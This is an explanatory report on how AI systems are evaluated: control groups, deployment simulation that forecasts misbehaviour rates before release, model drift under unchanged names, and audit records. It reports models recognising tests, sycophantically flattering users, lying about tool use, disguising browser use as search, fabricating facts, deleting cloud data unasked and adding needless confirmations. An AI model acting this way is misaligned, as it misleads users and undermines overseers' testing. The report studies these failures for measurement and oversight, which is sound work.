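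Some people do make good use of a model's knowledge. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students, in which those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students know which details matter and can judge a model's suggestions, so they may benefit much more than the public would. A result from one group of users is therefore weak evidence about another, and anyone who wants to know what a model will do for patients has to test it with patients.

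The same caution applies to tests of customer-service agents, which often use a language model to play the customer. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a comparison on τ-bench's shopping tasks in which an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on the simulated customer. Compared with real people, simulated customers made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately hard ones.

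Caban argues that such weaknesses multiply. If the tasks preserve 70% of what a test should measure, the simulated users 80% and the scoring 75%, the result preserves at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42%. Caban presents this as a rule of thumb. The percentage isn't a literal measurement, because the formula assumes that the losses are independent and Caban could not put a number on the scoring stage for any of the benchmarks examined. But Caban is right that careful scoring can't make up for unrealistic simulated users.

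### Measuring usefulness against a baseline

Bean and colleagues could say that the chatbots didn't help because they had a control group. Benchmarks rarely have one. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, argue that evaluators should measure utility, which they define as the change in what people can do because they use a system:

utility = capability with or after using the system − capability without it

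The baseline can be what people could do before they used the system, which shows whether they have learned or lost a skill. It can also be what they can do now without help, which shows how much the system assists them. A programmer might finish tasks faster with an assistant but slowly forget how to work without one.

Mondal and Bhardwaj collected 28 examples of systems that tested well but performed disappointingly in use. In one, a hospital program for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's validation but missed 67% of sepsis cases, while raising alerts for 18% of patients. They attribute these failures to three errors: using a convenient metric without evidence that it reflects the goal, mistaking short-term performance for lasting ability, and relying on averages that hide failures for some groups. They call the gap between testing and use systematic. Their examples show that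 the gap occurs in many fields, but not how common it is, because the collection has no comparable count of systems that worked as well in use as in testing.

For refunds, the obvious baseline is the employees' accuracy, which the shop can measure by comparing their recorded decisions on the same 400 requests with the answer key. An agent that scores 97% would apply the policy more consistently than employees who matched it 93% of the time, but less consistently than employees who matched it 99% of the time. In the second case, the agent might still cost less. The comparison needs some care because employees sometimes made exceptions on purpose, and the shop may want to keep those.

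The people around a system can also change its effects. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* describes a railway company that wants to use AI to rank job applicants. Hurried staff may pick the top-ranked applicant, so the ranking's effect depends on their workload as well as its accuracy. The paper recommends listing, before any testing, which questions can be answered from the system's outputs and which require observation in the workplace. The evidence can then inform a decision to go ahead or stop.

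The refund example assumed that employees catch every error, but an employee who approves 200 decisions a day may stop reading them. Testing the agent alone would not show how many errors employees miss. If they catch only half of the large-sums agent's errors, the approval step costs the shop 3.70 euros per request instead of 1 euro.

### When a ranking is enough

Patel and colleagues consider the objection that benchmarks only have to compare models, for which an aggregate score is enough. They agree that such a score usefully summarises a model, but doubt that the rankings hold in other settings. Mansouri and Arai also accept that ordinary scores remain useful for ranking.

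The objection holds in many cases. A researcher testing whether a new training method improves on the old one needs a comparison under equal conditions, and no deployment decision follows from it. A buyer who has already decided to use some model and wants a shortlist of three can also use a ranking, if the order is likely to hold for the buyer's own tasks. ImageNet's rankings held up well on new pictures even though the error rates rose. But Patel and colleagues cite a study of agents in which the correlations between rankings on six benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85, so a buyer should prefer a benchmark close to the intended work. A mistake at this stage does little harm if the buyer tests the shortlisted models again.

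A ranking is not enough when one option is to use none of the systems, because the best of five refund agents may still lose more money than the shop can accept. It is also not enough when the systems differ in ways the benchmark ignores, as the small-sums and large-sums agents do.

The shop can also look for an option between full independence and approving every request that its evidence does support, such as letting the agent work alone only on orders of up to 20 euros. At worst, every error wastes the full 20 euros and the agent is right only 95.3% of the time, the lower end of the interval. The expected loss is then 0.047 × 20 = 0.94 euros per request, which is less than the 1 euro an approval costs. This holds for both the small-sums agent and the large-sums one.

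The calculation counts only money paid out in error and leaves out customers whom the agent wrongly refuses. It also assumes that the agent is at least as accurate on small orders as on others, and that live customers resemble those in last year's records. The shop can roughly check the first assumption in its test results. To check the second, it can have employees review a random sample of the agent's decisions for the first few weeks, and raise the limit only if the error rate stays no higher than in the tests.

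## Forecasting behaviour in use by replaying real conversations

By reviewing a sample of the agent's decisions, the shop's employees learn how it treats customers, but only after those customers have dealt with it. A developer would rather know before a release how often a new model will misbehave. Most benchmarks are little help because there is no evidence of their predictive validity. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct method from OpenAI, in which the new model writes the next reply in real conversations with the old model.

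### Why conventional tests make poor forecasts

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had generally done well in pre-release tests. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead. It completed the release on 25 April and began a full rollback on 28 April.

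OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and its trial with users missed the problem even though it took place under realistic conditions. The trial tracked signs of whether people liked the replies, and people may well like a model that agrees with them. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which it thinks probably increased the sycophancy. The trial was therefore unlikely to expose the problem, because it measured the same kind of approval that the model had been partly trained to win.

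A test of the right behaviour can also give a wrong estimate of how common it is, because the test's prompts are unlike ordinary use. OpenAI's regular safety tests include "challenging prompts" from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. On these prompts, GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers about violent wrongdoing more often than GPT-5 did (4.1% compared with 1.8%). But Williams and colleagues found that the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies.

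### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would with real users, or worse because its actions appear to have no consequences.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were tests. The models' AUROC (the same measure as Desai and colleagues' AUC) ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. A model that can spot a test when asked may not consider the question otherwise, so these scores are closer to an upper limit on how well models detect tests unprompted.

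Evaluators also check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and count how often the model mentions being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, includes such a count by the evaluator Apollo Research. Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At its maximum setting, Astra did so in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because the model showed so much awareness of being tested and there was so little time for testing.

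It is less clear how much this awareness changes behaviour. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Sonnet 5 voices awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which voiced awareness had little effect, and another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition were separate abilities. But models can recognise a test without mentioning it, so comparing samples with and without voiced awareness may understate the effect.

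### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Choose users' messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Remove information that identifies the users, and keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message.
2. Discard the old model's reply and have the candidate model write a new one.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
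4. Fix a list of categories and the instructions for recognising each one, and have a language model classify every new reply. The share of replies in a category is the forecast for that category.
5. After the release, classify the new model's real replies with the same instructions and compare the rates.

If 20 of 200,000 new replies falsely claim that the model is working in the background, the forecast for that behaviour is 10 per 100,000. The sample contains users' requests in their usual proportions, so evaluators don't have to guess which situations will cause trouble.

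Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. Their forecasts may not hold for the conversations they left out.

Replayed conversations seem much harder to recognise as tests than conventional tests are. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations here, whereas a candidate model continues conversations that another model began. Li and colleagues found that how test-like a conversation seems depends partly on which model wrote it, even after another model has regenerated the last nine messages. A replayed conversation may therefore seem slightly unnatural to a candidate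 model.

### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent is harder to replay than a chatbot because its next turn may involve hundreds of tool calls, such as file edits or network requests. The files and websites may have changed since the original session. With live tools, an untested agent could also do the damage the developer is trying to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls with their responses, and read-only access to network services. To check realism, they showed a judge model a real and a simulated version of the same session and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated version as the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all four, close to the 50% expected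 from guessing.

OpenAI later used this approach to compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees. The classifier flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's replays and 73 of Sol's. The simulation was less convincing this time, with the judge choosing Astra's simulated version in 42.6% of cases. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. OpenAI puts more weight on the judge's choices because the original sessions came from several models. It also found a similar gap in misbehaviour between the two models after removing all tasks where either showed awareness. Even so, Astra's 9.6% rate is high for a method meant to avoid evaluation awareness.

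The shop could also replay recent requests to its refund agent with a new version of the model, but it would have to simulate the payment software so that no customer received a second refund.

### Forecasts and outcomes for GPT-5 models

Williams and colleagues tested their method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used conversations from each release to forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the next, which gave three sets of forecasts. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

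They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

They measured most errors as a ratio:

multiplicative error = the larger of (forecast ÷ actual rate) and (actual rate ÷ forecast)

The median error across all the forecasts was 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work. If the actual rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, an error of 1.5 means a forecast of either 15 or about 6.7. Half the forecasts were at least this close. Some were much worse, as these examples for GPT-5.4 show (all rates are per 100,000 replies):

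| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the browser tool as a calculator while appearing to search the web. The forecast rate of this behaviour in GPT-5.4 was about 21 times too low, the largest error for that model. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The requests then came from the right period, so any remaining difference had to come mainly from the simulation. They concluded that the simulation caused most of the largest errors, and that a perfectly faithful one would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about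 2.5.

The method was better at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Rates of disallowed content, such as hate or extremism, changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts in 7. With smaller changes included, deployment simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16. Three of the challenging prompts' misses were on extremism, where every model had an unsafe rate of zero on those prompts, so they couldn't predict any change.

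It takes much less work to forecast that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Deployment simulation beat this forecast for only 11 of GPT-5.4's 20 categories, and was no better on average by the team's preregistered statistical score (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues emphasise that it did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly where there was a large change, and developers don't know beforehand which categories those will be. On this evidence, a forecast of a large change is a good reason to investigate further, but the exact rate it predicts is less reliable.

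The search for unlisted misbehaviour has had one success so far. The team's retrospective check showed that the search would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before the model's release. Finding one fairly common behaviour is little evidence of how well the search would find others.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside evaluators can't normally use a developer's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) instead uses WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The participants had agreed to publication and received free access to earlier ChatGPT models. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour with those in OpenAI's private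 data.

The predictions were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the actual rate 95% of the time. For an actual rate of 10 per 100,000, a prediction within that range could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 110 per 100,000. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.65. An outside evaluator could use such predictions to tell very common failures from very rare ones, but not to establish that a rate had doubled.

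WildChat contains mostly short chats and few tasks for agents. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for the six categories most relevant to agents than for the others. This figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for a group of eight categories that includes all six, unless they averaged the errors differently or a few extreme cases dominate. It is plausible that errors are larger for the agent-relevant categories, but how much larger is uncertain.

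Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. When it was hidden from the classifier, the average error for those eight categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, though the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. For the 11 models that also had results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented scenarios, the two rankings were almost identical (0.97). But an OpenAI model judged the WildChat replies, and only OpenAI's models could be checked against private data. Other developers would have to make the same check before outsiders could rely on WildChat to estimate their models' rates.

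### What a replay can miss

Old conversations contain only what people asked an old model, so the forecast does not cover the new tasks people will bring to a more capable one. Changes in users' requests between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 caused only small errors, but this is reassuring only when the new model is similar to the old one. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations, because rates often varied more within a release than between consecutive releases. Changes to the models' instructions during a release may explain part of that variation.

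Each replay also ends after one reply, while in real use the model's replies influence what the user writes next. A sycophantic model might encourage a user's suspicion, and the user might then express it more strongly. In a replay, that model would reply to a conversation shaped by its more balanced predecessor. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but those experiments were preliminary.

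Rare harms require enormous samples. If a behaviour occurs independently with probability p in each reply, the chance of seeing it at least once in n replies is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a harm occurs once in ten million replies, a million replays have about a 10% chance of producing it at least once. A 95% chance takes about 30 million. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and it continues to use adversarial tests for rare, severe harms. The shop has far fewer conversations. If it replayed 5,000 and never saw the agent threaten a customer, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,700.

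Comparing the forecast with the "actual" rate can miss classifier errors, because the same classifier produces both figures. Suppose it misses half the replies in which a model lies about its tools. A true rate of 20 per 100,000 would then be measured as 10 in both the replay and real use, and the forecast would look perfect. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would add about 10 per 100,000 to both figures, which is as much as the whole measured rate for some categories.

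The errors may also differ between models. OpenAI compared Astra with Sol using a classifier that relied on the chain of thought, but it found that Astra's chain of thought reveals less about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. Flags may therefore have fallen from 73 to 34 partly because the classifier missed more of Astra's misbehaviour.

People can check for false alarms by reading the flagged replies. Missed cases are much harder to find. In the example of lying about tools, someone would have to read about 10,000 unflagged replies to expect to find one.

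## Recording what was tested and detecting changes in the model

The shop's score of 97% is for the whole system the staff tested, and the model is only one part of that system. If the supplier swaps the model or an employee rewrites the instructions, the score was measured on a system that no longer decides refunds. The staff can detect such a change only if they know exactly what they tested.

### What to record

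Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, propose a common reporting format, based on 52 papers about evaluation practice and interviews with 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. They sort the contents of a full report by stage of work:

- Design: the goals, what the test measures, and how the designers developed and validated the items.
- Before the run: the protocol, the scoring rules, any items held back, and precautions against contamination.
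- The run: the settings, the logs, and anything the evaluators changed along the way.
- Lifecycle: who can get the data, and who maintains the benchmark.
- Publication: the results, and what other people need to repeat the test.

Each score also has an address that shows where it came from. For example, the address for GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" shows that the score is the model's accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, one benchmark in the MATH family, and that the testing company Artificial Analysis published it.

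To rerun a test, other evaluators need at least the temperature (how randomly the model picks its words) and the maximum response length. For agents, they also need the software that ran the agent and the plan and limits for the run. Reuel and colleagues checked 50,461 published combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5% lacked at least one of these details. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported a model's result on the same benchmark, the developers gave none of the basic details and the outside evaluators gave 16.6% of them on average. The evaluators may have kept better records privately, but readers can't use those.

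These minimum details leave out hardware and random seeds, and a setting may not describe what happened in the run. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models on moral dilemmas. At the "low" reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 5 did no reasoning in 99.1% of its responses. Huang also intercepted what command-line programs send to a model and found that the program for Claude, even in its barest configuration, added about 500 characters to a 1,295-character test prompt.

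For the refund agent, a useful record contains:

- the model name the shop requested, the name that came back with each response, the access route, and the time;
- the full text sent to the model, including anything the software added, with a hash (a short code that changes if even one character of the text does);
- every setting, including those left at their defaults, and how much reasoning the model did;
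- the version of the order lookup, the copy of the order records, and any limits on time or tool use;
- the 400 requests, the answer key and the scoring program;
- every raw response, including failed calls and retries.

Most of this costs nothing to save during the test and may be impossible to recover a year later.

### What a model name guarantees

An alias is a general name that a provider can point to a newer model at any time. A dated snapshot, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, is supposed to keep referring to one version. If the developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters), the shop can download them and use the same file indefinitely.

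An alias is a poor label for a test result because the model behind it can change. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 under an alias twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A name with a version number can also be redirected to a different model. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, according to Facchini's *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026).

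Facchini examined 43 passages from the documentation, policies and contracts of five model providers and one hosting company. None of the contracts guarantees a stable model. The firms' stated notice periods for retiring a generally available model range from none to six months, and in both cases Facchini could check, the actual notice was shorter. OpenAI, for example, gave three months' notice for gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 instead of six, though its policy allows less for safety or compliance reasons. One person classified the passages with help from a language model, so nobody has measured how much a second reader would agree.

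A dated snapshot keeps the model fixed, but the provider may still change how it runs the model. OpenAI warns in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can alter the same model's output. Anthropic's promise of stability does not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. In July 2026, Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5 with unchanged weights and a new safety filter.

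Faults can have the same effect as deliberate changes. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three overlapping faults that made Claude's responses worse during August and early September. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. Another sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third came from a compiler, a program that translates code for the hardware, and sometimes caused the software to exclude the most probable next word.

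Anthropic's own evaluations had not shown the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. A fault is also harder to detect when it affects few requests. The routing error at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, or about three in a test of 400. In its worst hour it affected 16%, or about 64 in 400, but a test on another day would have missed this peak.

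The shop can control these changes by running downloaded weights on its own servers, but its serving software and hardware can still affect the output. In the *Calibrated Instrument* study, one unmodified open-weight model's score varied by up to about 3 percentage points between server instances. Two samples from the same model typically differed by about as much, so this is weak evidence of a server effect, but it is still a good reason to compare versions on the same server.

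### An audit repeated after a year

Facchini writes mainly about fairness audits, which test whether a system treats groups of people differently. New York City requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools and accepts a result for up to a year. If a tool runs on a provider's model, that model may change long before the year is over.

Facchini's theory of "evidence anchoring" is about where the audited property lies and who controls changes to the model. The property may belong to one model or to a whole class of models that learned it from similar data. Either the organisation that answers for the system or a provider may control the model. When a whole class shares a bias and a provider controls the model, the theory predicts that the bias will outlast any one model, but a measurement of it will stop being valid when the provider changes the model. The organisation may be unable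 to see when that happens, and it then has to answer for the current model using evidence about one that may no longer exist.

The theory distinguishes version drift, in which the provider keeps the model but serves it differently, from product drift, in which the provider replaces or removes the model.

To test the theory, Facchini had language models act as venture capitalists. Each prompt described a start-up and its founder, and the model decided whether to invest and how many euros to put in. Within a study, the business descriptions stayed fixed while the founder's name and university changed. The 36 names signalled two genders and six origins. The six universities were Harvard, Oxford, Tsinghua and a less prestigious university from each of their countries. Each model judged all 216 combinations of name and university 25 times, which took 5,400 calls per run. The runs took place in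 September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026 and totalled 248,400 calls.

Of the four models in the first round, only gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available under the same name and through the same access route a year later. Facchini had saved the prompts, and the prompt files from the two years were byte-for-byte identical.

The audit measured nine effects on the amount invested. The table gives each as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. A positive value means the average was higher for the group named.

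| Effect | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name (compared with White American) | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Han Chinese name | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Kurdish name | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Latinx name | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Roma name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Chinese university (compared with US) | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
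| British university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

A joint test of all nine effects found a difference between the two Septembers (p = 0.005), but it is harder to say which effects changed. If every call counts as separate evidence, the advantage for elite universities and the penalties for Chinese and British universities shrank, and the advantage for French names disappeared. But each origin is represented by only six names, and an auditor wants conclusions that hold for other names too. When Facchini treated the 36 names as the units of evidence, no single effect changed significantly after correction for nine tests.

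The advantage of an elite university fell from 16,950 to 12,966 euros. In an exploratory analysis, almost all of the decline came from the comparison between Harvard and the University of Utah, where the gap fell from 29,269 to 17,629 euros. The gap between Oxford and Sussex barely changed.

The result is good evidence that the two runs differed, but weaker evidence of a lasting change. The main evidence of how much this model's results ordinarily vary is a single rerun after five weeks. For four of the nine effects, the change over the year was at least four times as large as the change over those five weeks. For the female, Latinx and Kurdish effects, the two changes were similar in size, so these effects may just vary from run to run. In the same five weeks, the elite advantage in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose significantly, from 0.71 to 0.88, although the requested and returned model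 names and the settings stayed the same. If a served model's results can change this much in weeks, two measurements a year apart can't distinguish a lasting change from a fluctuation.

Facchini acknowledges that the 2025 responses don't include which model answered, and that the theory took its current form after the first two rounds of data. The cause of the change in gpt-4.1 is also unknown. OpenAI's documents describe the kind of infrastructure change that could explain it, but don't report one for that period.

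### What carried over to new models

Facchini's second study compared each of the four original models with its successor. The models favoured founders from elite universities in all 16 runs, but the nine effects taken together differed between original and successor in every pair. With DeepSeek's newer model, the gap between elite and other founders in the share who got any money rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have missed this and reported an improvement, because the elite advantage among funded founders fell from 30,435 to 9,403 euros.

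The choice of scale can also mislead. Cohen's d rose from 0.23 for the older Mistral model to 0.51 for the newer one, although the gap in euros fell slightly. Cohen's d divides the gap by the spread, and the newer model's amounts varied much less.

Only OpenAI's pair of models could be tested on the same day. In the other three pairs, the models were tested a year apart, so a difference in results could reflect the new model, the elapsed time, or both.

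The third study tested six models on six kinds of business, from bookkeeping software to second-hand children's clothes. The elite advantage was significant in 33 of the 36 combinations, and the three exceptions all came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The size of the advantage varied considerably between businesses, even within one model.

Facchini recommends auditing whole classes of models, because the evidence can still hold when the model changes. The results support this for the direction of a bias. Auditors in 2025 could have predicted that the next year's models would favour elite universities, but not how strongly, or whether the bias would affect the decision to invest or the amount invested. A regulator who sets a numerical limit still has to test the model in use. So does the shop, because its claim is about one agent's error rate.

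### Other reports of change under an unchanged name

In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew wide attention to changes in models by comparing the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to Facchini's summary, the versions differed greatly in how they handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code. Models don't change equally in every respect, however. Facchini also cites a later study in which an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 gave largely consistent responses to tests of 18 biases in managers' decisions.

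Huang reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed over seven weeks while its name stayed the same. A measure of how strongly the order of the printed options influenced its answers shifted by 0.091. Huang tried to separate the effect of time from that of using a different client program, but had only 11 matched groups of questions for this. The remaining difference, which combined the effects of the client and a few days' gap between collections, could not be distinguished from zero. The finding covers one measure on one model, and it doesn't show what Anthropic changed, if anything.

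A more dramatic but more doubtful case comes from *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026). GPT-4o judged an agent that chose among 11 ways of prompting, and the agent gradually came to favour those the judge preferred. Liu measured how much the preferences the agent learned on one kind of task affected those it then developed on another, with 0 meaning no effect. In May 2026, the average over eight runs was 1.18. In June, with the same procedure and the same dated snapshot of GPT-4o, the result was exactly 0 in all eight runs. Liu calls a silent update of GPT-4o the only plausible explanation.

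Other explanations are plausible. Both sets of runs reached GPT-4o through an intermediary company, which could have changed something. When Liu tried the same snapshot through another access route on 27 June, the effect returned, at 1.25 in one version of the procedure and 1.01 in another. Exact zeros are also suspicious in a procedure that picks its strategies at random, and a program that failed to read the judge's answers could have produced them. Liu excluded another GPT-4o result from the same paper, also a zero, as a data artefact. Something between the researcher and the model changed, which is a good reason to record the access route.

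### How to detect a change

To learn whether the refund agent has changed, the shop can follow this procedure:

1. Keep a fixed set of requests, with the answer key and the full record of the first run, and don't use them to improve the agent.
2. Run the whole set again at once, with nothing changed, and once more within a few days. The differences show how much results vary anyway.
3. Run it again later, under the recorded conditions. How much later depends on the risk and on what the provider announces.
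4. Compare the runs request by request, both overall and for each type of request.
5. If the difference is larger than ordinary variation, look for causes on the shop's side first. Comparing hashes will reveal an edited prompt, and rescoring the saved responses will reveal a change in the scoring.

The later comparison means little without step 2. When Huang sent identical prompts again days or weeks later, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a different answer in 1.2% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2.5%, and GPT-5.6 Luna in 14.4%. Luna's answers differed slightly more often after about three days than after about 14, which suggests randomness rather than gradual change, though the three-day figure is based on only 126 answers. Even so, each model's average position on the dilemmas barely changed.

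For the comparison in step 4, a useful number is the share of requests whose outcome differs between versions. If an outcome is simply right or wrong:

share that differs = (right before and wrong now + wrong before and right now) ÷ all requests

change in accuracy = (wrong before and right now − right before and wrong now) ÷ all requests

The share of outcomes that differ between versions can reveal a change that average accuracy does not. If the old and new versions each make 12 errors on the same 400 requests, but on different ones, both are 97% accurate. Yet 24 outcomes (6%) differ, and customers who used to get correct decisions now get wrong ones.

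Suppose the shop's immediate rerun differs from the original on 8 requests, or 2%. Three months later, 24 outcomes differ from the original. The agent now gets 18 requests wrong that it used to get right, and it has corrected 6 earlier errors. That is a net loss of 12 correct outcomes, which lowers accuracy from 97% to 94%. The 95% interval for the fall runs from about 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The estimated accuracy is now below the 95% that the shop claimed.

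The share of requests that count as different doesn't show whether the agent got better or worse, or what the errors cost. If the agent used to overpay by 5 euros on a request and now overpays by 180, the outcome is wrong both times and the request doesn't count as different. The share also leaves out errors that both versions make and changes in anything the shop doesn't score, such as politeness. Ordinary randomness also contributes to the share, so the 6% is meaningful only when compared with the 2% from the immediate rerun.

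### The smallest change a test can detect

A rerun that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one. The *Calibrated Instrument* study shows how to work out what a test can detect. It measured "disposition drift", meaning changes in tendencies such as seeking extra resources or complying with harmful requests. The resource-seeking test had 30 questions, each in six wordings. Because answers to different wordings of one question tend to agree, the study counted these as 30 independent questions rather than 180.

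The testing began with a null test, in which each of 40 versions of two models answered every question twice. The true difference between a version's two sets of answers was zero. On the resource-seeking questions, the 95% intervals wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers, and 2% to 16% came from the model that classified them. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more than using a better classifier.

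The smallest detectable change is the change that a test would find 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level:

smallest detectable change = 2.8 × standard error of the difference

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which sets the significance level, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting the change. A shop that wants a 90% chance has to accept a smallest detectable change that is 16% larger, or use more requests. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many requests, as does halving the width of an interval.

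For right-or-wrong outcomes on the same requests, the standard error is roughly the square root of the share that differs divided by the number of requests. Suppose the shop expects 2% of outcomes to differ by chance and another 3% because the agent has got worse:

standard error ≈ √(0.05 / 400) ≈ 0.011

smallest detectable change ≈ 2.8 × 0.011 ≈ 0.031

With 400 requests, the shop can expect to detect a fall of about 3 percentage points, but will often miss a fall of 1 point. For the 20 or so requests about damaged goods, it could detect only a very large change.

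When a comparison finds no change, the study reports the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% interval. Of the 8 outcomes that differed in the shop's immediate rerun, 5 got worse and 3 got better, so accuracy was half a point lower, with a 90% interval from −1.7 to +0.7 points. If the staff had found this after three months, they could have reported that any fall in accuracy was probably no larger than 1.7 points, but not that the agent was unchanged.

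The smallest change a test can detect also depends on what the test measures and the settings used. With reasoning on, the model Qwen3.5-9B gave the desired answer to about 95% of the questions on resource-seeking, so its answers varied little and a change of about 3 points was detectable. With reasoning off, the smallest detectable change was 6.5 to 8 points. On 35 single questions about harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points.

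The reasoning setting mattered even more. To make Qwen worse on purpose, the study trained it on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, its answers on resource-seeking were only 1.2 points worse than those of a version trained on correct advice, well within the noise, but with reasoning off they were 30.4 points worse. An operator who tests with reasoning on and later turns it off to save money could expose a change that the test missed. The study used two small models and deliberate changes, so it can't show how often providers' updates have such effects, but it supports repeating the test under every setting the shop might use.

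### Systems that learn in use

The procedure assumes that the agent stays the same between runs unless somebody changes it. Some systems change on their own because they save notes on earlier cases, adjust their instructions, or continue training on the results of their work. If the refund agent notes that an employee once accepted a broken lamp without a photograph, it may stop asking other customers for photographs, even though the model's name, weights and settings are unchanged.

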